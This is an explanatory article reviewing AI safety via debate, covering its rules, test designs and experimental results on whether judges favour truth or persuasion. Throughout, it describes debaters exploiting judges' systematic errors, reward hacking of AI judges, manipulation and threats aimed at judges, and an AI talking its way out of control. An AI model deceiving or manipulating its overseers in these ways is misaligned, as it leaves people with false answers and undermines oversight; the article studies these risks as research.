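# Does AI debate reward persuasion over truth? The pessimists' prediction and the evidence

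## How AI debate works and how it is tested

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot check unaided. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). OpenAI's short companion post, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the judge to a juror who knows less than the expert witnesses but may still be able to tell which has the better case. Since the reward goes to the system that convinces the judge, the method trains for persuasion, which its inventors admitted "sounds dangerous". Whether it also trains for truth depends on the rules of the debate, and the evidence on this depends on how researchers have altered those rules to test them.

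### Where human feedback runs out

Developers already train AI systems on human judgment, and this works for many tasks. If people can do a task, the system can learn by imitating them. If they cannot do it but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip (an example from Irving and colleagues), they can score the system's attempts, and the system can learn to get high scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this kind of scoring to language models' answers.

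Training rewards high scores, so when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the scorer to notice, a model can be rewarded for a bad answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful without necessarily making it truthful. The same problem arises when another AI model does the scoring (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model in training comes to exploit the systematic errors of its AI judge, and reports that this happens faster when the judge is weaker.

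A second AI system can be asked to point out flaws in the first one's answer. But its criticism can also be mistaken, and a person may be no better at judging the criticism than the answer, so the criticism needs to be criticised too, and so on. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange, attacking each other's claims until the disagreement comes down to something a person can check.

### The rules of the game

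In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues has five rules.

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

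The judge follows a simple instruction, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself (self-play), which keeps the two sides equal in skill. People do not have time to judge every debate that training would need, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them most of the time. After training, no debate is needed, and the system gives the answer it would have opened with. The purpose of the debate is to produce a reward for training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the hope that, if the set-up rewards honesty, the systems will become honest through reinforcement learning.

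The case for AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They present this claim as empirical and say it could hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

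"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska". That answer is hard to judge alone, because a better destination may exist that nobody has mentioned. Bob answers "Bali". The judge can compare two places more easily than rank the whole world, and Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then says that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that, so Alice is now ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

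The debate continues even when the judge feels certain. In the example, the judge might have been sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three, but a relevant fact was still missing both times. If Bob had made up the two-week service, Alice would only have had to say so, and the dispute about holidays would have narrowed to one fact about passport offices that the judge could look up. An opponent can attack the weakest part of a false claim, so the debater defending it has to protect every part.

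The debaters also leave out nearly all the possible arguments, such as comparisons of beaches or average temperatures. If Alice had dropped Alaska at her second turn and said "Hawaii", she should have lost, since that would have conceded that Bali beat Alaska. A debate follows a single line through all the possible arguments, and that line is informative only if both debaters are good enough to pick the points that matter. For example, an honest debater who has never heard of expedited passports loses to a dishonest one. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Given perfect play, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle a much larger class of problems by debate (PSPACE) than by inspecting single answers (NP).

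### Free choice and assigned sides

Irving and colleagues write that "no one is forced to lie" in their proposed form of debate. Both debaters pick their own answers and may well pick the same one. In nearly all the experiments, researchers instead take a question with a known answer, instruct one debater to defend that answer and the other to defend a false one, and count how often the judge sides with the truth.

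The 2018 paper also assigned sides, in a small test with images. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time; with six pixels chosen by the competing programs, the true side won 88.9% of the time. The justification was that if an honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play as well as possible would end up honest. Assigning sides also has a practical benefit, because human debaters left to themselves might both tell the truth out of habit, and the experiment would then never show what happens when one of them lies. Michael and colleagues give a similar reason, that assigning answers guarantees that every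 debate sets a correct answer against an incorrect one.

Such a test gives limited information about debates in which the debaters choose which answer to defend. Suppose that a judge picks the true side in 76 of 100 debates between equally skilled debaters, and that two debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. A debater free to choose then does better with the truth whatever its opponent does. Against a truthful opponent, it wins 50% of the time if it also tells the truth and 24% if it defends the falsehood. Against an opponent defending the falsehood, it wins 76% of the time if it tells the truth and 50% if it defends the falsehood too. But 76% is an average. If the 24 debates that the false side won are mostly about questions of a recognisable kind, a system in training can learn to spot those questions and give the false answer. An experiment that does not train the debaters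 will not reveal this, however high the judge's average accuracy.

The result also depends on how well the model assigned the wrong answer can lie. Developers have usually trained the models in these studies to be helpful and honest, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, caution that it is unclear whether findings on such models carry over to deceptive ones. Michael and colleagues saw this problem when they had GPT-4 argue alone for an assigned answer. GPT-4 lied so poorly that it gave away the answer, and human judges reached the right verdict 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

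### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

That test of GPT-4 arguing alone used consultancy, a design that Michael and colleagues introduced as a comparison for debate. One system, the consultant, defends an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge knows these odds and may question the consultant before deciding. Consultants usually get twice as much space as each debater, so that the judge reads about as much text in both designs and the main difference is that the consultant has no opponent.

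Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a human faces a single expert who may be deliberately misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

Consultancy is a flawed baseline because a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time does not argue for falsehoods in half its conversations, so forcing a consultant to do so makes the single-speaker arrangement look worse than it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, and they also tested versions with some freedom of choice.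 In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would itself have given. In open debate, one debater does the same and the other must take the opposite side. They left for later work a debate in which both sides choose their answers and may agree.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) follows the original rules more closely. One model proposes a solution, a critic may agree or disagree, and both can win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also let a generator produce its own answer, but their critic's reward is one minus the generator's. If six of eight judge votes accept the solution, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Their critic therefore gains as much from persuading the judge to reject a correct solution as a wrong one, an incentive the 2018 proposal was meant to avoid giving any debater.

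### Hidden texts and verified quotes

Debate is meant for supervising systems more capable than the judge, but in 2018 such systems barely existed. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Most of the early language experiments used this setup, called information asymmetry.

Researchers testing debate usually took their questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. Each question has four possible answers and concerns a text of about 5,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers had read the whole text. To identify questions that skimming would not answer, the researchers gave five people 45 seconds each with the text. If most of them chose wrongly while readers with unlimited time chose correctly,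 the question went into a subset labelled HARD. One of the easier sample questions, which someone who hasn't read the story could only guess at, asks what a character called Russell fears most: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever.

For debate, researchers keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one from the four options, and they mostly use HARD questions about old science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. In Khan and colleagues' version, each debater writes up to 150 words in each of three rounds, so the judge reads at most 900 words before answering a question about a text of some 7,000 tokens.

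An AI debate needs some facts that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues observed that one cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. In the QuALITY experiments, quotations from the story supply these facts. A debater marks a passage as a quote, software checks whether those exact words appear in the story, and the judge sees the result and is told to trust only verified quotes. Without this check, Khan and colleagues note, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. The check covers only the wording, so a debater can still quote a line out of context or draw a false conclusion from it. The judge then relies on the opponent to produce the passage that corrects the impression.

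Hidden-text experiments thus measure how well debate brings out evidence. They reveal less about how debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning. To study that case, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where judge and debaters see the same material and the debaters' only advantage is being stronger models. Elasky and colleagues likewise show their judges the whole programming problem and the proposed solution, and test whether a critic helps them check it.

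### Accuracy, persuasiveness and the need for a baseline

Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly, so researchers need to know the correct answers to compute it. Persuasiveness is the rate at which judges side with a given debater, which researchers can measure without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues have two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides so that neither benefits from being assigned the easier answers. The debater that wins more than half of the debates is the more persuasive.

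To compare many debaters at once they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 about 76%. Each debater also gets separate ratings for defending correct answers and defending incorrect ones. The truth advantage is the first rating minus the second. When a model debates a copy of itself, a truth advantage of 200 points should give a judge accuracy of about 76%. If practice added 100 points to both of a debater's ratings, it would become much more persuasive, but judge accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy would fall only if the debater's rating for defending incorrect answers rose more than its rating for defending correct ones.

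In consultancy, nobody argues back, so persuasiveness alone does more damage than in debate. If a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong, the judge will be right on 90% of the questions where the consultant defends the correct answer and 10% of the rest. That averages to 50%, the same as guessing.

Judge accuracy should be compared with what the judge could have done alone. With two options, guessing gives 50%, but a model may have seen the story in its training data and a person may have a good hunch, so Khan and colleagues first asked judges to answer with neither the story nor any arguments. AI judges got 48% and humans 60%, compared with 76% and 88% with debate. On tasks with no hidden text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate also beat consultancy, but gave weaker judges little or no improvement over answering the question directly.

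In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, which gave them a baseline for measuring its effect. They chose obscure scientific and technical topics and designed the experiment so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging without any planted belief, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be chance (p = .068), but it gives no sign that debate helped.

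## The prediction that persuasion would beat truth, and the replies

The people who proposed AI debate were also among the first to describe how it could go wrong. Irving and colleagues devoted a long part of their 2018 paper to "Reasons to worry". There they admitted that the method sounds dangerous, because training a system to be as convincing as possible resembles training it to deceive. They also asked whether humans just believe what they want to hear. If the first debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, and the opponent's rebuttal rests on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, the judge may never be persuaded. Psychologists use the term belief bias for people's tendency to rate an argument more by whether they already agree with its conclusion than by whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues also considered a stronger form of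 manipulation, in which a misaligned AI talks a person into something dangerous through text alone.

These were worries, not forecasts. The authors offered some answer to each, did not estimate the probability of failure, and said that only experiments could settle how human judges would behave.

### What later critics said

Irving returned to the subject in 2019 with Amanda Askell, in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits them with the idea that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum level of ability. This idea does not establish whether people meet that minimum. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, added that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or resort to bribes and threats. The debater would not need to be able to carry out a threat, as long as the judge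 believed it could.

Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) covers persuasive AI in general, including companion bots and assistants, and its prediction is weaker than its title suggests. She imagined an AI that about half the people it talked to would trust more than any other source, even after being warned that it might be lying. She put a 15% chance on this becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called her numbers "very made-up" and guessed that the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard scenarios of misaligned AI. One part of her reasoning applies to debate. She wrote that developers who train on customers' reactions will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuader.

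The most direct statement about debate comes from Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), whose "Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols" is a call for solutions. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows in theory that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

All these writers hedge with "could", "may" or "might", and none goes as far as saying that persuasion *will* beat truth. The stronger claim is still worth setting out as an argument, because the disagreement over debate is mostly about one step in that argument.

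### The argument in three steps

1. Training rewards a debater when the judge sides with it, and for nothing else.
2. Verdicts depend partly on the truth and partly on other things, such as what the judge already believes, how confident a debater sounds, or who spoke last.
3. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so debaters will learn to exploit those other things.

Step 1 holds by design. Irving and colleagues considered softening it, for instance by rewarding both debaters when both are honest. But nobody can define honesty in advance in a form a reward could use, so two debaters could earn the reward by telling matching lies. The researchers concluded that the change made things worse, so they kept the game adversarial. They also pointed out that systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning already learn to fool their reward functions, so debate did not create this problem.

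Hardly anyone disputes step 2, but step 3 is the weak point. Training reinforces a trick only if, against an opponent who is free to answer, the trick wins more often than honest argument does. Whether that happens depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Two hypothetical judges each decide 100 yes-or-no questions. When one debater argues for the true answer and the other for the false one, each judge gets 80 questions right on average. When both debaters give the same answer, each debater wins half the time.

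In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, one judge has a 20% chance of error on each, whatever the debaters say. Another judge is reliably right on 80 questions and reliably wrong on the other 20, because on those the false answer matches a popular belief. A debater that always tells the truth then faces one that tells the truth except on those 20 questions.

| | Judge who errs at random | Judge who errs on 20 popular falsehoods |
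|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy with assigned sides | 80% | 80% |
| Win rate of the selective liar against the truthful debater | 44% | 60% |
| Correct opening answers once training has settled | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With the random judge, the selective liar wins 40 of the 80 questions on which the debaters agree and only four of the other 20, so lying makes it win less often. This would still be true if the judge were right only 55% of the time, though training would need more debates to detect the advantage of telling the truth.

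The liar wins the same 40 and all of the other 20 before the judge with the popular beliefs. Training then pushes both debaters towards the 20 falsehoods. Once they agree on those, neither argues for the truth, so the debates give no sign that the judge is wrong, and users of the finished system get 20 wrong answers.

Whether more judges would help depends on the same distinction. To reduce belief bias, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and teaching people to judge better. If three judges err independently 20% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three hold the same popular beliefs, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that a vote preserves errors the judges share. Voudouris and colleagues argue that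 juries could reduce judge hacking, an idea that Carro and colleagues went on to test, and they raise the diversity of the jury as an open question. They also argue for assessing a judge on the worst claims that a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards, rather than on average performance.

### The digit game

The 2018 paper contains a small case of such steering. In the digit game described earlier, Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance on random pixels of the pen stroke and then left it unchanged. They did not train the debaters. Before each move, a search program played out 10,000 possible continuations and checked how the judge would rule at the end of each. This full access to the judge approximates a debater that is as good as training can make it. The rules also favored the liar, which argued for each of the nine wrong digits in separate games and won the image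 if any of the nine worked.

Even so, the judge chose the correct digit for 88.9% of images when six pixels were revealed, and with four pixels debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of this gain depended on a rule that the liar must name its digit before anyone reveals a pixel. Without this rule, the liar could adapt its story during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. Accuracy was then 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

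With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but in the debates the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The authors think this is probably because the rules let players reveal only pixels that belong to the stroke. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player needs to show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rules didn't allow.

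So skilled players found the judge's systematic weakness, as expected from step 3, and judge accuracy still rose by almost 30 points. Neither result clearly carries over to language, because the players could choose pixels misleadingly but could not lie about a pixel, sound confident or flatter anyone. The weakness was also easy to diagnose, and an obvious rule change would remove it. Nobody has a comparable account of the errors human judges make when reading arguments.

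### Can the opponent expose the trick?

The main reply to the pessimists is that an equally strong opponent will expose any trick because that helps it win. To make this easier, Irving and colleagues proposed that the opponent need refute only one of the other side's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. They also proposed letting each debater see the other's internal computations from earlier turns, which they say would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

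For this to work, the opponent must find the flaw and the judge must recognise it as one, and having equally strong debaters guarantees neither. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debates that split a problem into subproblems, notes that finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating it. This difference did not matter in the 2018 complexity argument, which gave debaters unlimited computing power, but real systems have limits. In the paper's own protocol, the opponent only needs to know which subproblems the final answer depends on most. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose another protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that no one can locate.

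Even if the opponent finds the flaw, it still has to convince the judge. Irving and colleagues describe a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point is misleading, the opponent should win, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing point. They suggested giving judges explicit instructions for this situation. Noticing a trick may also not help the judge much. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) coded judges' written explanations and found no association between accuracy and whether a judge remarked on an argument's appeal to bias, though its samples were small.

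The reply is strongest when the judge can check a short refutation, such as a quotation from a story the judge can't otherwise see, and weaker when the refutation needs many steps or premises the judge finds strange. Irving and colleagues worked through such a case, a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long. They thought a judge might settle it by checking a single inference between terms the judge doesn't understand, but added that this would probably leave readers uneasy.

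### Do short statements limit manipulation?

Irving and colleagues also addressed outright manipulation of the judge. They thought it unlikely that one short sentence could take over a person's mind. If statements are short, a manipulator needs many of them, and the opponent can respond between them. They added that early attempts might show up in the results, for example if one debater suddenly began to win whenever it went first. They did not claim that this covers an AI that avoids manipulation until its first successful attempt would free it from control.

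*The "AI Debate" Debate*, an online discussion of the proposal, describes a different safeguard, in which the judge is sealed in a room and the debate ends when they leave. Debaters then gain nothing by tricking the judge into going out to run some code. This removes one motive for manipulation, but a debater can still mislead the judge about the question under debate without any unusual powers. A false answer that matches the judge's beliefs fits in one sentence, and researchers have allowed debaters more than that. Carro and colleagues, for example, set the limit at 100 words per turn.

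Limiting a debate's length can also hurt the honest side. Kovařík and Carey demonstrate this most clearly, with a mathematical model in which no debater can lie and the judge reasons almost perfectly.

### When a careful judge still gets it wrong

In Kovařík and Carey's "feature debate", the world is a list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to a question is a number that depends on some of these facts. Both debaters know the whole list. Each proposes an answer, and then they take turns revealing one true fact at a time for N rounds. The judge starts with the right probabilities for every fact and updates them correctly after each statement, except that it treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. It then favours the debater whose answer is closer to its final estimate.

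Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is always the true one when both sides play as well as possible. A debate meets this standard if either debater alone can reveal every fact the answer depends on. If the answer depends on even one fact more than a single debater can reveal, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

They describe three kinds of question that debate handles badly. One kind is unfair to one side. Suppose a machine is safe only if all six of its parts work. Each part has a 50% chance of working, and all six in fact work. In three rounds, the honest debater can show that three parts work, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know whether the other three parts work and puts the chance that the machine is safe at one in eight, so the answer "unsafe" wins.

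Stalling works similarly. A dishonest debater reveals a fact that looks like a fatal problem, and the honest one must use a turn to reveal a second fact that solves it. If each apparent problem takes several facts to explain away, the honest debater runs out of turns and the judge goes with a first impression that may be wrong.

For other questions, partial evidence settles nothing. If the answer depends on whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even, each newly revealed part can reverse it. The judge either stays at 50% until the end or becomes very confident and changes sides after every statement, depending on what they expected beforehand.

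These failures don't require a gullible judge, so this objection differs from the one about rhetoric. More rounds would help in all three cases, but they would also give a manipulator more turns. The failures are worst cases, but Kovařík and Carey suggest they might become the norm if the judge's starting beliefs are biased. They also found that debate does well when each argument is a separate piece of evidence, as with the pros and cons of a car. The strengths of the arguments then add up, and both sides do best by picking their strongest points. The judge's remaining error depends only on how much evidence each side hasn't presented.

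The model also suggests a practical check. If swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues had proposed a similar check, asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, the debate isn't working.

### What if both sides may argue for the truth?

The last reply is that debate doesn't require anyone to deceive. Both debaters may defend the same true answer, so no adversary is rewarded for fooling the human. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters trying to be convincing would compete by finding details and counterarguments that their opponents had missed.

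Letting debaters choose which answer to defend helps only when the true answer would win. On the 20 popular falsehoods in the example above, both debaters choose the same wrong answer, whereas with assigned sides one of them would at least have argued for the truth.

The same authors also worry that free choice could make training unstable. Two debaters may learn to be honest and, with no lies to attack, lose the skill of pointing lies out. One of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. Developers of game-playing systems have sometimes avoided such cycles by training against a pool of older opponents, though this isn't always necessary and doesn't always work.

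### Three claims that experiments can test

"Persuasion will beat truth" is too broad to test in one go, because debates can improve in one respect and get worse in another. It contains three narrower claims:

1. Making debaters more persuasive lowers judge accuracy.
2. Presentation that adds no evidence moves verdicts.
3. Training pushes debaters towards such presentation.

To test whether more persuasive debaters lower accuracy, researchers need debaters of varying persuasiveness and questions with known answers. A debater may become more persuasive by finding better evidence, which should raise accuracy. Accuracy falls only if the debater arguing for the true answer loses some of its advantage over its opponent.

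To test the effect of presentation, researchers must keep the facts the same and change only the tone, confidence or style. The line between facts and presentation is not always clear. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. A style that sways people who hear only one side may also have much less effect once an opponent answers.

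Testing the claim about training requires experiments that train debaters, or at least select the arguments that win. If researchers instruct a debater to use flattery and the judge falls for it, they have found a weakness in the judge, but they don't yet know whether training would lead a debater to flatter unprompted. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and it wins more often than the honest arguments it competes with. Debaters can also learn tricks while judge accuracy rises during training, if they get better at finding evidence at the same time, so researchers have to check separately whether debaters are learning to exploit the judge.

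## Experiments with debaters that were not optimised to win

Several research teams have run debates without training anyone to win them, using either people or language models prompted with what to argue. Such experiments measure how much advantage the debater arguing for the truth has before either debater has been trained to persuade the judge. They can't show whether training would keep, enlarge or destroy that advantage. The starting point still matters, since training reinforces whatever already wins debates.

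### Short debates about a story the judge can read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue about QuALITY stories. Each writer read a story and wrote up to 500 characters in favour of one of two answers, adding one to three supporting quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

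The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds to look through the story and answer each question. On some questions they also saw the quotations, and on others they saw both the quotations and the arguments. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions came out in the same order on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments did not.

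In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. Workers were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long. A longer argument may contain more evidence, so this doesn't prove that padding works, but it is a small early sign of an error that a trained debater could exploit.

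Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed to help because neither writer could answer the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a second round, in which ten writers rebutted the existing arguments, again with quotations. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

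Judges who saw the story and the quotations answered correctly 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals too. Judges answered wrongly 17.5% of the time without the arguments and rebuttals and 20.7% of the time with them. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement. Two of the researchers graded a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7 for both sides and somewhat higher for the side defending the right answer.

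These two null results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. The judges could search the story, and the comparison groups saw the same quotations as the judges who read arguments, so any gain had to come from the writers' commentary on evidence the judges already had.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and used human debaters. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy with a human consultant (p = 0.04). The best two judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 human debates, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, because the researchers ranked the judges by accuracy on these same debates, but it suggests that the choice of judge matters. When judges said they were at least 95% certain, they were right only 88% of the time.

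Michael and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, and debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 was a poor debater because it found less evidence. Relative to their length, its speeches contained less than half as much quotation as those of the human speakers, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also a poor liar, as described earlier.

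A weak debater therefore affects the comparison between debate and consultancy in two ways, because it brings less evidence to a debate and does less harm when it argues alone for a falsehood. Improving the model could widen the gap, as it would find more evidence in debates and lie better in consultancies. Khan and colleagues, who also hid the story but used stronger debaters, found that debate beat consultancy.

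The most likely reason debate helped in one set of experiments and not in the other is that the first hid the story from the judges. A judge who can't see the text learns something from every quotation, while Parrish and colleagues' judges could look up passages themselves. The length of the debates explains less. Parrish and colleagues' writers had only one or two turns, but the second turn added nothing measurable. Parrish and colleagues also compared debate with quotations alone, while Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, which is easier to beat. GPT-4's results suggest that the quality of the debaters matters too, but it can't explain the null results, because the human writers in those experiments were competent.

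### Problems the judge can see in full

In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges instead of human ones, on tasks that also included coding and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy, but when the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, it gave judges little advantage over answering the question directly. Carro and colleagues report that debate in that study could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when judge and debaters were the same model. This suggests that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested that the results may also have been weak because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so the task may be unfamiliar to them.

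Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of that model acted as the critic and was free to agree, and a weaker model acted as the judge. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

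The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The researchers also reviewed the judges' written verdicts to see whether each judge had worked through the solution itself or only summarised what the speakers said.

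| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
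| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The checking rates cover only correct verdicts. The gain in the first row depended partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by comparing how well the critic told correct solutions from incorrect ones with how well the judge did so when it saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two it was little or no better, leading by 0.7 points for the small Qwen models and trailing slightly for gpt-oss. Where debate helped, judges who read the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic itself, in effect adopting its better judgment. Most of the benefit came from fewer false approvals, which fell by 7 to 10 points, while wrongful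 rejections hardly changed.

Further argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the openings reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The inventors of AI debate expected much of its value to come from the back-and-forth, in which an opponent exposes a lie. But this critic could agree with a solution it thought was correct, so it had no reason to lie and there were few lies to expose. The experiment doesn't show whether rebuttals would help against a deceptive debater.

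The two judges that stopped checking are more concerning. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge usually worked through the solution itself, but with one it mostly accepted and repeated the critic's opinion. This didn't reduce its score, because the critic's opinion was about as good as its own. If training had rewarded the critic for winning, a judge with this habit would have offered little resistance to misleading arguments. The study has only five pairings, and the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

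### Judges who start out wrong

Pessimists worry more about judges who already believe something false than about judges with no opinion, who can be persuaded of the truth fairly easily if the evidence is good. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this worry with claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges included people with mainstream or sceptical views, and AI models given human personas. Every type of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. AI judges with personas were the most accurate, at 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Debaters who know their judge's background could tailor their arguments to the judge's prejudices, but here this knowledge didn't reduce accuracy, perhaps because both debaters had it and neither had been trained to exploit it.

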